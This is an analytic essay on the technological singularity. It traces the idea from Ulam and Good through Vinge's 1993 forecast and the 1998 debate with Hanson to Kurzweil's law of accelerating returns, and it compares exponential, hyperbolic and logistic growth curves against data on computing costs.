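# The technological singularity: Vinge's and Kurzweil's forecasts of accelerating growth, and the case that growth curves flatten

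## What is a technological singularity?

A technological singularity is a forecast point at which technological change becomes so fast or so strange that earlier ways of predicting the future fail. The reasoning is that people use existing knowledge and tools to learn and build more, so progress should speed up and eventually outrun the institutions and habits that people rely on to cope with change. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, made the idea famous. Both expected the singularity before the middle of the twenty-first century, but they had different reasons and meant slightly different things by the word.

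### Where the word comes from

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), a memorial article that Stanislaw Ulam wrote about his friend, the mathematician, for the American Mathematical Society's *Bulletin*. In one sentence, Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam gave no argument or date, and he does not make clear which of the two men chose the word.

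It is also unclear what sort of singularity the two mathematicians had in mind. Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition*, suggest the kind that comes from dividing by zero, as when 1/x grows without limit as x approaches zero, but they admit that this is a guess. Mathematicians call that kind a pole. They use "essential singularity" for a worse kind of point, near which a function takes values arbitrarily close to every number. In that sense, the phrase has more to do with unpredictability than with size, though the two may not have meant it so precisely in conversation.

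I. J. Good, a British statistician, introduced intelligent machines to the idea, which Ulam's sentence does not mention. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote of an "explosion" that would begin once people could use a machine to design a better one. Later writers quote the version in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

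Much of this argument follows from the definition, since a machine that outdoes every human designer will, more or less by the meaning of the words, improve on human designs. The definition does not establish that each improvement makes the next one easier, and Good wrote "unquestionably" instead of giving a reason. He said a little more about the step from ordinary to superhuman intelligence. B. V. Bowden had objected on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could fairly probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost, though he did not explain where the factor of two came from.

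Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted both Ulam's sentence and Good's definition, and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Without it, he thought, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, returned to technology in general. His law claims that technologies improve exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next, and he based a long book on it four years later.

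### What people mean by it

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010) lists nine senses of the word "singularity", each with its proponents. Some are similar; for instance, technology that speeds up its own development is hard to separate from accelerating change in general. Five of the nine differ enough to matter for the argument.

Accelerating change is the broadest sense of the term, and it is where Sandberg places Kurzweil. Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change along with it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil wrote that growth would become so steep as to look vertical, while the rates themselves would "still be finite". It would look like a rupture in history to people who had not enhanced their own biology. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, he called discussions of infinity irrelevant and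 agreed that exponential growth is smooth and continuous. But a smooth exponential has the same doubling time everywhere, so no date on it is special. Even the "knee", where the line on a chart seems to turn upwards, moves when the chart is redrawn to another scale. Dating a singularity on such a curve therefore requires a threshold from outside it, such as the pace at which unaided people can no longer follow events.

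Vinge uses the term for a limit to prediction, the point at which people must discard their models because minds greater than theirs are driving events. He compared the gap between those minds and humans to the gap between humans and the lower animals. This definition does not depend on a growth curve, so a forecaster could accept it without believing that technology follows any mathematical law. Kurzweil holds a milder version. He compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer cannot see, but maintains that people can still draw meaningful conclusions about what lies beyond it.

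In one sense, due to Good, the singularity is an intelligence explosion, in which smarter systems improve themselves with strong feedback. Sandberg observes that Vinge's essay mixes several meanings of the term and that its account of how the change comes about restates Good's. That seems right. Vinge relies on the explosion as the cause and uses "singularity" to name its effect, the failure of prediction.

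The term also has a literal mathematical sense, a finite-time singularity, in which the rate of progress goes to infinity at a definite date. Sandberg found few people, if any, who think this plausible. Kurzweil comes nearest to it in the epilogue of his book, where he speculates that a civilisation able to create and colonise other universes could push its intelligence past any finite level. Yet the name has led some critics to suppose that everyone who uses it predicts an actual infinity, and to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Both Sandberg and Nagy and colleagues answer that an infinity in a model is a sign that the model stops applying somewhere before that date, because the system shifts to a different kind of behaviour. Physicists treat the infinities in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity in much the same way, and keep using the theories elsewhere. This is a fair answer,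 but it means that the model can't be used to predict what happens after it breaks down, and the new behaviour might be stagnation.

In the last sense, which is nearly the reverse of the popular one, growth follows an S-curve and the singularity is its midpoint, where change stops speeding up and begins to slow. Sandberg credits this sense partly to Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil whose chapter *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* has a section headed "There are No Exponentials. There are Only S-Curves". Sandberg suggests that knowledge could follow such a curve if nature holds only a finite number of useful facts, because the remaining facts get harder to find as people discover more of them. A singularity in this sense may already be over. In one attempt to chart progress in physics, D. J. LePoire put the midpoint at 1925.

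What counts as evidence also depends on which sense of "singularity" is meant. Long records of output, population or computing power can help test claims about accelerating change and S-curves, because both describe a process that should already be under way. Sandberg doubts that such records can support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. Steady growth up to the day somebody switches on Good's machine would be consistent with either.

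### Three growth curves

Most of the quantitative dispute is about which of three curves describes progress. To define them, suppose three quantities all start at 1 and at first grow by 2 percent a year. X is the size of a quantity, and X′ is its yearly increase.

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage per unit of time. If X′ = 0.02X, for example, X doubles about every 35 years.

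In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity rises. The simplest case is X′ = 0.02X², where the rate is proportional to the size, so X grows at 2 percent a year at size 1, 4 percent at size 2, and 20 percent at size 10. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, and the third 6.25. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 50 years, and the curve reaches infinity at year 50.

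Logistic growth, the S-curve, begins almost exponentially and levels off at a ceiling. Sandberg writes it as X′ = r(K − X)X, where X is the growing quantity, K is the ceiling and r is a constant. The percentage growth rate is proportional to K − X, the room left to grow, so it falls as X rises. If X starts at 1, the ceiling is 10 and r is about 0.0022, growth starts at 2 percent a year. The yearly increase is largest at the midpoint, when X reaches 5, in about year 99.

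With growth compounding continuously, the three quantities stand as follows.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic (ceiling 10) | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 1.62 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 2.5 | infinite |
| 100 | 7.4 | 5.1 | – |
| 150 | 20 | 7.6 | – |

An observer in year 50 would have trouble telling the exponential from the S-curve. The two differ by about 7 percent, which is less than the likely error in many historical series, even though the exponential will reach about 20 by year 150 and the S-curve will never pass 10. If the logistic curve levels off at 100 instead of 10, the gap in year 50 is under 1 percent. A good exponential fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that no ceiling exists. But a ceiling may also be so far away that it makes no difference for a century, so pointing out that nothing grows forever does not refute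 a forecast about the next few decades. Showing that a curve will bend soon requires either data from near the bend or an independent reason to think the limit is close.

Hyperbolic growth can be distinguished from exponential growth sooner than a slowdown can. By year 25, the hyperbola is a fifth higher than the exponential, and the gap widens quickly after that. Past data are therefore more useful for detecting growth that has been faster than exponential than for anticipating a slowdown.

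Forecasters and their critics often confuse two meanings of "accelerate". A quantity can grow by a larger amount each year, or, in a stronger sense, its percentage growth rate can rise. The exponential quantity in the example adds 0.02 in its first year and about 0.4 a year by year 150, but its percentage rate never changes. Only the hyperbola accelerates in the stronger sense. An economy that grew by a steady 10 percent a year would be growing very fast, but its growth rate would not be accelerating. Even a quantity with a rising percentage rate reaches infinity in a finite time only if the rate rises quickly enough.

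### The argument as a chain

The case for a singularity has four links, and any of them could hold while the next one fails.

1. Learning feeds on itself: what people or machines have learned makes them better at learning more. Factory costs that fall with experience count in favour of this link, and a falling yield from each unit of research effort counts against it. The most direct test today is whether AI systems are shortening the work of building their successors.

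2. Growth accelerates. Kurzweil's law asserts this for technology in general, and his forecast depends on it. Vinge's depends on it much less, since a superhuman machine could start an explosion in a world that had been growing at a steady rate. The opposing claim is that each technology, and perhaps technology as a whole, follows an S-curve. Records of world output over many centuries can show whether growth rates did in fact rise, and whether they are still rising.

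3. The economy changes regime. Faster progress in some technologies has to carry over into output as a whole, and other parts of the economy may hold it back. The crux is whether machines that replace human labour, including the labour of researchers, could make the world economy double far more quickly than it does now.

4. A singularity follows. What this last link requires depends on the sense of the word. An infinity requires particular mathematical conditions on the feedback. Vinge's singularity requires minds greater than human ones, and a reason to think that prediction fails once they exist. Kurzweil's requires exponential trends to continue for decades, and because he and Vinge both attached dates to their forecasts, the years since then provide a partial test.

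## What did Vernor Vinge predict, and why?

Vinge predicted that people would create minds more intelligent than their own, probably between 2005 and 2030, and that ordinary forecasting would fail once such minds existed. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The column described a coming transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" (quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*). Vinge thought this prospect already made it impossible to write realistic stories about an interstellar future. He returned to the idea in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) and in *Technological Singularity* (1993), which appeared in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*.

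That article is a slightly changed version of a talk Vinge gave in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. The text of the talk contains the full argument and circulates under several titles, including *The Singularity* (Vinge, 1993).

### The four routes and the dates

Vinge named four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman mind. People might become so closely connected to computers that they could reasonably be called superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

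Vinge counted having four routes as a reason for confidence, since success by any one would be enough. But he also wrote that three of them, computers, networks and interfaces, depend "in large part" on better hardware. If hardware stopped improving, those three would probably fail together, leaving only biology.

Vinge thought that superhuman intelligence might appear in enhanced people before it appeared in machines. He used the name "intelligence amplification" for work that makes people more intelligent by connecting them to computers and to one another. He thought this was very likely easier than pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, and he suspected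 that the internet might bring about the singularity before anything else did.

Vinge based the date largely on progress in computer hardware, which had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. He stated the forecast in three slightly different ways. In the abstract he wrote, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and added that the human era would end shortly after. Thirty years from March 1993 is 2023, and here he predicted only the means by then. In the body of the essay he expected superhuman intelligence itself to be created within the same thirty years. He then gave calendar dates, because Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and a forecast of "thirty years from now" can be postponed indefinitely. "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after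 2030," he wrote. The event is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and he expected the transformation of human life to follow it, perhaps within "a month or two (or a day or two)".

The hardware estimates Vinge reports cover much the same years as his forecast of 2005 to 2030, though he does not derive those dates step by step. In August 1992 the computer maker Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years (2002 to 2032). One minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believe, and that computers might therefore fall short by a factor of ten billion. If hardware power doubles every two years,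 computers would close the first gap in about 20 years, around 2012, and the second in about 66, around 2058, so the date depends heavily on how much a neuron computes.

Vinge also expected the software to be tricky to develop, with many false starts, so that machines would not become self-aware until hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. His outer limit of 2030 therefore looks early, since Moravec's range for the hardware alone extends to 2032.

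### Why progress would speed up

Vinge based his argument for rapid progress on how quickly natural selection, humans and machines can find out what works. Natural selection tries each change in the world itself, so a species adapts no faster than its generations pass. Humans can imagine the results of an idea and reject most bad ones without acting on them. An engineer, for example, can see that a beam is too thin before building the bridge. Vinge thought this ability lets people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, and that machines would run the same kind of simulation much faster still.

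So far, this argument implies only one large increase in speed, after which progress might settle at a new, faster pace. Vinge adds feedback by claiming that the new minds would also work on building better minds, "on a still-shorter time scale". This is Good's intelligence explosion with an explanation of where the speed comes from. Vinge supports it no more firmly than Good did. He writes that "there seems no reason why" progress would not take this form, which puts the burden of proof on doubters.

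The comparison is also weak because a simulation is only as good as its model, and without a good model someone has to do the experiment. The philosopher Max More made this objection to Vinge in 1998, arguing that a very fast mind would still have to wait for the results of its experiments and rely on slower people. If a research project takes two years, half spent thinking and half spent waiting for cells to grow or machines to run, a mind that thinks a million times faster still needs a year. Speed therefore helps most in subjects that thought and computation can settle alone, such as mathematics and much of programming, and least where knowledge has to come from a laboratory or a factory.

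### Why prediction would fail

Vinge claimed that the kind of mind that makes decisions would change, and every forecast about human affairs holds at least that fixed. He thought that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology could do, had been among the first to notice the problem. They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years in the future. Now their most careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall" much sooner, because their stories soon needed characters cleverer than any author.

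How much people can predict about a superhuman mind depends on its kind, and Vinge distinguished two. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like a human one that runs much faster. People can say a fair amount about such a mind, since they know roughly what a clever person does when given more time. "Strong superhumanity" is a different kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

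In the magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge described what a strongly superhuman mind might be like. It could exchange thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows, copy parts of itself, merge with other minds, and expand or shrink its self-awareness to suit the problem. He observed that the usual ideas of good and evil assume isolated minds that stay the same and communicate through narrow channels. Much of economics and law arguably makes a similar assumption, so the tools people use to predict one another would no longer apply to such minds.

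A single generation of strongly superhuman minds would be enough to cause a failure of this kind, even if no curve reached infinity. Moravec later wrote equations for Vinge's idea, and some of them do reach infinity. Vinge explained in 1998 that he took the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics for the idea of a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description has to replace it. He admitted that the name's hint of infinity was probably its greatest weakness.

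Speed still matters to the argument in practice, because observers can build new models of a new kind of mind if they have fifty years to get used to it, but not if they have only a weekend.

### Why it might not happen

Vinge took seriously the possibility that the singularity would not happen, and he kept developing the idea for more than a decade. In 1993 he mentioned the arguments of the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle against thinking machines, and the chance that neurons are far more powerful than they appear. If any of this proved right, he thought the singularity might never come. Hardware would level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the design work needed to improve it further. The world would then have very powerful computers but no thinking machines. This would look like a golden age but would also be "an end of progress",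 much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

These are all technical failures, and Vinge did not think governments could prevent a singularity that was technically possible, even if all of them understood the danger and feared it. He thought each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or artistic advantage that a ban only ensures somebody else gets there first. He also listed signs that the change was coming: machines taking over higher and higher levels of work, lasting technological unemployment, and radical ideas becoming commonplace ever more quickly.

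By 1998 his main worry was software. Moore's law describes the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip. Half in jest, Vinge proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the most that a software system can achieve rises only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. If that power doubles every two years, its logarithm rises by the same fixed amount every two years, so exponential progress in hardware produces only linear progress in what the machines can do. Vinge said that he was not claiming this as a true principle, and that he had given no way to measure the effectiveness of software. Yet when he ranked the possible futures in September 1998, he put a failure to manage software complexity second, behind a very sudden singularity arising from networks of many small processors and ahead of intelligence amplification.

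Vinge later described this failure in more detail. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he described an equilibrium between hardware and software in which memory chips and other simple, regular structures keep improving while other hardware levels off. He devoted a whole talk to the theme in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), given to the Long Now Foundation, a group that promotes long-term thinking. In that scenario, large software projects first fail so badly that their owners have to abandon them. Since nobody can exploit more powerful hardware, demand for it falls and manufacturers slow down. Moore's law ends even though no physical barrier prevents further progress, and materials research then stagnates, partly because it lacks better computers. Vinge called these years the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured elderly nerds in 2040 wandering about and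 asking what had happened to the singularity.

For the longer run he sketched three futures without a singularity:

- A return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, which might end civilisation.
- A golden age with a smaller population and a high standard of living for everyone.
- A "Wheel of Time", in which disasters knock civilisation down and it recovers, again and again.

He found the wheel much more plausible than the golden age, and he urged people to build self-sufficient settlements away from the Earth as insurance. But according to a note on the slides, he still regarded the singularity as "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future. Since 1993, his case that it might not happen had shifted from philosophical arguments to economic ones, which were easier to check. Anyone can observe whether big software projects keep failing and whether buyers lose interest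 in faster chips.

### The 1998 discussion

The most searching early criticism came from a debate that the economist Robin Hanson organised in 1998. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity tended to wander, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and the argument continued for two weeks in September on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Vinge reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress and that progress would then become "qualitatively less understandable" than before.

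In *Singularity* (Hanson, 1998), a post to the list, Hanson paraphrased Vinge's mechanism as the claim that rates of progress increase with the speed of the processors involved. His main objection was that history fits this claim badly, if economists' usual measures of progress are valid. Growth sped up enormously over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, he wrote, although the processors doing the work, human brains, ran no faster. In the twentieth century, computers became vastly faster and growth hardly changed.

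The earlier acceleration shows that growth can speed up for other reasons, which is compatible with Vinge's argument. The twentieth-century record is harder to reconcile with it. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated this on the list. Hal Finney, a programmer, suggested a threshold: computers had added too little to the world's total brainpower to show up in the figures, and would matter once they made up most of it. Hanson replied that even if total computing power was what counted, and it kept growing at its current rate, the economy might double every two years, which he doubted was fast enough for Vinge. That would still be growth of 41 percent a year, which is extraordinary by any historical standard. Hanson had shown that processor speed and economic growth do not move together in any simple way. This did not rule out Finney's threshold, but there was no evidence for it either,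 since no machine had yet done the inventing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young writer on AI, had offered a more explicit version of the feedback. In his scenario, researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, and computers equal to humans take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year because they now run twice as fast, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so the total never exceeds four years. Hanson answered that if the pace depended on research effort in this way, twice as many hardware researchers should halve the doubling time, and nobody expected that. Yudkowsky conceded that the scenario illustrated positive feedback but was not plausible as it stood, partly because it assumed that doublings could continue without end.

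Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, raised the "resistive term" objection. He wrote that adding a term for friction can stop any equation from running off to infinity, and that the real world always supplies some friction, such as breakdowns, power failures and resentful neighbours. For example, the hyperbolic curve X′ = 0.02X² reaches infinity in year 50. Subtracting a drag of 0.0002X³ makes the curve level off at 100, but its growth rate first climbs from 2 percent a year to 50 percent, in about year 51. Friction therefore removes the infinity but still allows a burst of very fast growth, unless it is strong enough to slow growth early. Vinge had never claimed that growth would become infinite. He accepted Benford's point about infinity and said it would be interesting to see what form the resistance took, objecting only that superhuman minds probably wouldn't stay dependent on human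 infrastructure for long.

The dispute over unpredictability came closer to a settlement. Vinge had prompted it by telling *Wired* in 1995 that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", a remark kept in Elon University's collection of predictions. Hanson held that human thought is general. A goldfish understands nothing about people because it cannot think in abstractions, but people can, so they could grasp a higher mind at least in outline, if slowly. Finney argued that even insects have a crude model of the world that works. A butterfly's model treats a human as a large animal to avoid, and lice and ants have benefited from people without understanding them. The comparison is fair, but a crude model works only until the more intelligent side decides to act against the other, as people did against lice with insecticide, which the lice could not have foreseen. Michael Nielsen,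 a quantum physicist, pointed to limits that bind any mind, such as the apparent impossibility of signalling faster than light.

Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he increasingly found a more moderate picture plausible. In that picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, but would draw on extraordinarily good intuition from a vast machinery beneath it. He defended with confidence only the milder claim that progress in a superhuman world would be different in quality and harder to understand. That claim is much weaker than saying the future is an opaque wall, and it leaves forecasters with useful work to do.

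Vinge said much less about speed. More expected superhuman minds to change the world over years or decades. Vinge answered him by referring again to the analogy with evolution, and added that a slow transition would be far safer and that he hoped for one. Hanson gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle". Hanson concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come with superhuman minds, and that Vinge had not defended his dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast, which were not part of the concept.

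The complaint about speed and dates seems justified, and these were the radical part of the forecast. As Hanson had remarked, most thoughtful people would grant that a billion years of technology might produce minds beyond present imagining. Vinge expected such minds within a few decades, mainly on the evidence of the hardware curve, and expected the transformation to follow in a few years or less. Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, thought that relying on the hardware curve was a familiar mistake. He argued that people always focus on whichever quantity is about to peak, and that before computing power it had been population and then energy. Vinge agreed that people do this, but he thought computing power deserved the attention because, unlike population and energy, it has a plausible connection with the creation of superhuman intelligence.

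## What is Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns?

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the idea that each generation of tools helps to build the next. He meant it to explain the steady improvement of computer hardware, which Vinge had taken as given, and to show that the improvement would outlast any particular kind of hardware. He thinks the law holds for any evolutionary process, including the evolution of life, which he believes technology continues by other means.

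Kurzweil complains that most forecasters assume change will continue at its present pace. His best example is the human genome. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he recalls that in 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it. Even allowing for better methods, they expected the whole job to take a century or more. But if output doubles each year, the work ends during the fourteenth year, and the project did finish slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

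### How the law works

*Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (Kurzweil, 2004) fills in several steps that Kurzweil's 2001 essay passed over quickly. The argument starts with feedback, in which better computers reduce the work of making the next ones. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004 they were designing new ones on computer workstations, which worked out many of the details, and automated factories did most of the building. Kurzweil adds that improvements multiply, so if a new circuit doubles a machine's speed and a new processor design doubles it again, the machine runs four times as fast.

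As computing gets cheaper, people also find more uses for it and spend more on it, and some of that spending pays for research. The computer industry consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s, and by 2005 its yearly revenue exceeded a trillion dollars. Kurzweil thinks this feedback raises the percentage growth rate, so that computing grows double-exponentially. But the feedback has a limit, because an industry cannot outgrow the economy forever. Once its share of the economy stops rising, spending on computers can grow only as fast as the economy does.

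Kurzweil uses the word "paradigm" for one way of doing a job, such as computing with vacuum tubes. He holds that each paradigm follows an S-curve and eventually stops improving, but that overall growth continues because another paradigm takes over. As the old method stalls, investors fund research into a successor, which is usually already in use in some niche. In the 1950s, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer make them smaller and still hold a vacuum. By then, around 1960, transistors had a strong market in portable radios.

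Kurzweil responds to the common objection that exponential growth always exhausts some resource, as when rabbits in a new habitat multiply until food and space run short. He argues that an evolutionary process draws on two resources that are hard to exhaust. One is the tools and knowledge it has already built up, and the other is the variety in its surroundings, which for technology means human ingenuity and changing markets. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computing, but he does not expect computing to reach that limit this century.

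The takeover seems the weakest step in the argument. When a technology stalls, people have a reason to look for a successor, but one may not exist or be ready in time. A series of S-curves adds up to an exponential only if the successors arrive on schedule, and Kurzweil expects this because it has happened before, mainly in computing.

Kurzweil's broadest statement of the law is that evolution increases "order" exponentially. By order he means information that fits a purpose, which is different from the amount of information. Doubling the length of a file of radiation readings adds data but no order, and a simple theory can have more order than a complicated one. Kurzweil gives no way to measure how well information fits its purpose, so nobody can check whether order grows exponentially. But people can measure what he calls the "returns" of the process, such as its speed or cost-effectiveness.

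### Computation per dollar

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of how much computing $1,000 has bought since about 1900, in constant dollars. For the 2001 essay he plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers, which belong to five paradigms:

- electromechanical calculators, of the kind that processed the 1890 American census
- machines built from relays
- vacuum-tube computers, including the one that predicted Eisenhower's election for the broadcaster CBS
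- computers built from separate transistors
- integrated circuits

Moore's law covers only the last of these. The chart is therefore a good reply to anyone who expects computing to stop improving when engineers can no longer shrink transistors. Kurzweil thought they would reach that limit by 2019, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth paradigm.

Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the points for Kurzweil's 49 machines curve upwards. He estimated from them that the doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by about 2000. The smooth curve he fitted to the points gives similar doubling times of about 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000.

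Kurzweil took the data from ordinary secondary sources. *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, the source list for the chart in the 2005 book, includes several online chronologies of computing, a 1996 article from the magazine *BYTE* and a 1961 history of computers in the US Army's Ordnance Corps. He used many of the same sources for a second chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, which extends the curve to 2100. Chronologies list the machines that somebody thought worth remembering, so they are a reasonable source for the best machines of each period but not for typical ones.

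Independent estimates by the economist William Nordhaus support the size of the improvement. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he found that performance had improved on calculation by hand by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used. In an earlier version, *The Progress of Computing*, he put growth between 1940 and 2002 at close to 50 percent a year, a doubling about every 1.7 years. Kurzweil's fitted curve averages 51 percent a year over the same period.

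Nordhaus found a major break in the computing trend around the Second World War, while Kurzweil sees a rate that has been rising all along. If computing sped up once, when electronics replaced moving parts, a forecaster should expect a steady doubling time from then on, but if Kurzweil is right, the doubling time should keep shrinking. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* reports that storage, bandwidth and computation all improved faster than exponentially over long enough periods, but that the data did not show which of several growth laws was right. A single break would also make a long series look faster than exponential.

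The estimated growth rate also depends on the measure used. *Trends in the cost of computing*, a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reports that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years. For floating-point operations, the arithmetic that scientific programs mostly use, they estimated that tenfold growth took 7.7 years. Those figures imply doubling times of about 1.7 and 2.3 years.

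Some measures stopped improving exponentially. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* notes that processor clock speed did so in 2004. The clock speed trend line in Kurzweil's 2005 book, which he took from an industry road map, therefore proved wrong. Chip makers kept adding transistors and began putting several processors on one chip. Kurzweil prefers to measure computation per dollar because it includes improvements at every level of design, so one component can stall without ending the trend.

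It is not obvious why so many competing firms should produce such a regular curve. Randy Isaac, head of basic science at IBM, thought Moore's law was only a set of expectations and goals that the industry had adopted, but this cannot explain the decades before there was an industry to set goals. Kurzweil compares technology to a gas, which obeys reliable laws as a whole although nobody can predict the path of one molecule. The comparison is loose, because there are far fewer computer makers than molecules in a gas and, unlike molecules, they can act on forecasts.

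### What changed in 2024

Kurzweil applied the law to "all of technology" in 2001, but stated it more narrowly in his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*. There he says that information technologies like computing get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He includes biology where it has become a matter of handling information, and reports that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about 99.997 percent since 2005. The narrower law is easier to test, but it applies to the rest of the economy only if, as he claimed in 2005, everything of importance will eventually consist of information technology.

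The main chart now starts in 1939, with programmable computers, because earlier machines are harder to compare with modern ones. In a note, Kurzweil says that rougher estimates going back to the 1880s fit the trend. The change is sensible, but it removes most of the early twentieth century from the chart, and the slow doubling in that period was part of his evidence that the rate of doubling rises.

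Kurzweil's estimate of the doubling time has also lengthened, from about a year in 2004 and 2005 to about sixteen months in 2024. He reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, whereas doubling every year for eighteen years would have given a factor of about 260,000. The 2024 book also gives a 1.6 trillionfold gain since 1959, which implies an average doubling time of about twenty months between 1959 and 2005. By these figures, progress in computing sped up after 2005, but by less than the earlier books suggested.

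Even a doubling time of sixteen months may be too short. The LessWrong post *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* mentions recent analyses that put it at two to three years. The post disputes these estimates because a 2023 graphics card fell on the trend when added to Kurzweil's old plot. One card is weak evidence, but Kurzweil also plots only the best-value machines available, which may improve at a different rate from the rest.

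### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known conclusion from the law is that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He bases this figure on the paradigm-shift rate, his term for the overall pace at which people develop and adopt fundamentally new methods, rather than on the price of computing. He thinks this rate doubles every decade.

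Suppose the rate of progress doubles every decade and is 1 in 2000, so that one calendar year brings one year of progress. The rate is 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020, and 1,024 in 2100. If each decade counts at the rate it reaches at its end, the 2000s bring 20 years of progress, the 2010s bring 40, and the 2090s bring 10,240. The total for the century is 20,460 years, about half of it from the final decade.

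This method overcounts progress because the rate reaches its closing value only at the end of each decade. If the rate rises continuously, the twenty-first century brings about 14,800 years of progress. Kurzweil also says that the twentieth century amounted to about 20 years of progress at the 2000 rate, and that the 25 years after 2000 would bring a full century's worth. Both figures match the closing-rate method, which suggests that he used it throughout.

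| Period | Each decade at its closing rate | Rate rising continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2000 | 20 years | 14 years |
| 2000–2025 | 100 years | 67 years |
| 2000–2100 | 20,460 years | 14,800 years |

The correction does not affect Kurzweil's claim that this century will see about a thousand times as much change as the last. Ten doublings give a factor of 1,024 under either method, so the claim only restates his assumption that the rate of change doubles every decade.

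A more serious problem is that "progress" has no unit. Measuring its rate requires choosing something to count, and different choices give very different answers. Computing power per dollar, if it doubled every year, would rise by a factor of about 10³⁰ in a century, while a quantity that grew by 2 percent a year would rise about sevenfold. Kurzweil's evidence for the paradigm-shift rate is mostly the time new technologies take to spread. He says the printing press took about a century, and mobile phones and the web only a few years. But faster adoption does not show that inventions of equal importance are arriving more often. He also plots lists of historical milestones, which depend on what their compilers thought important.

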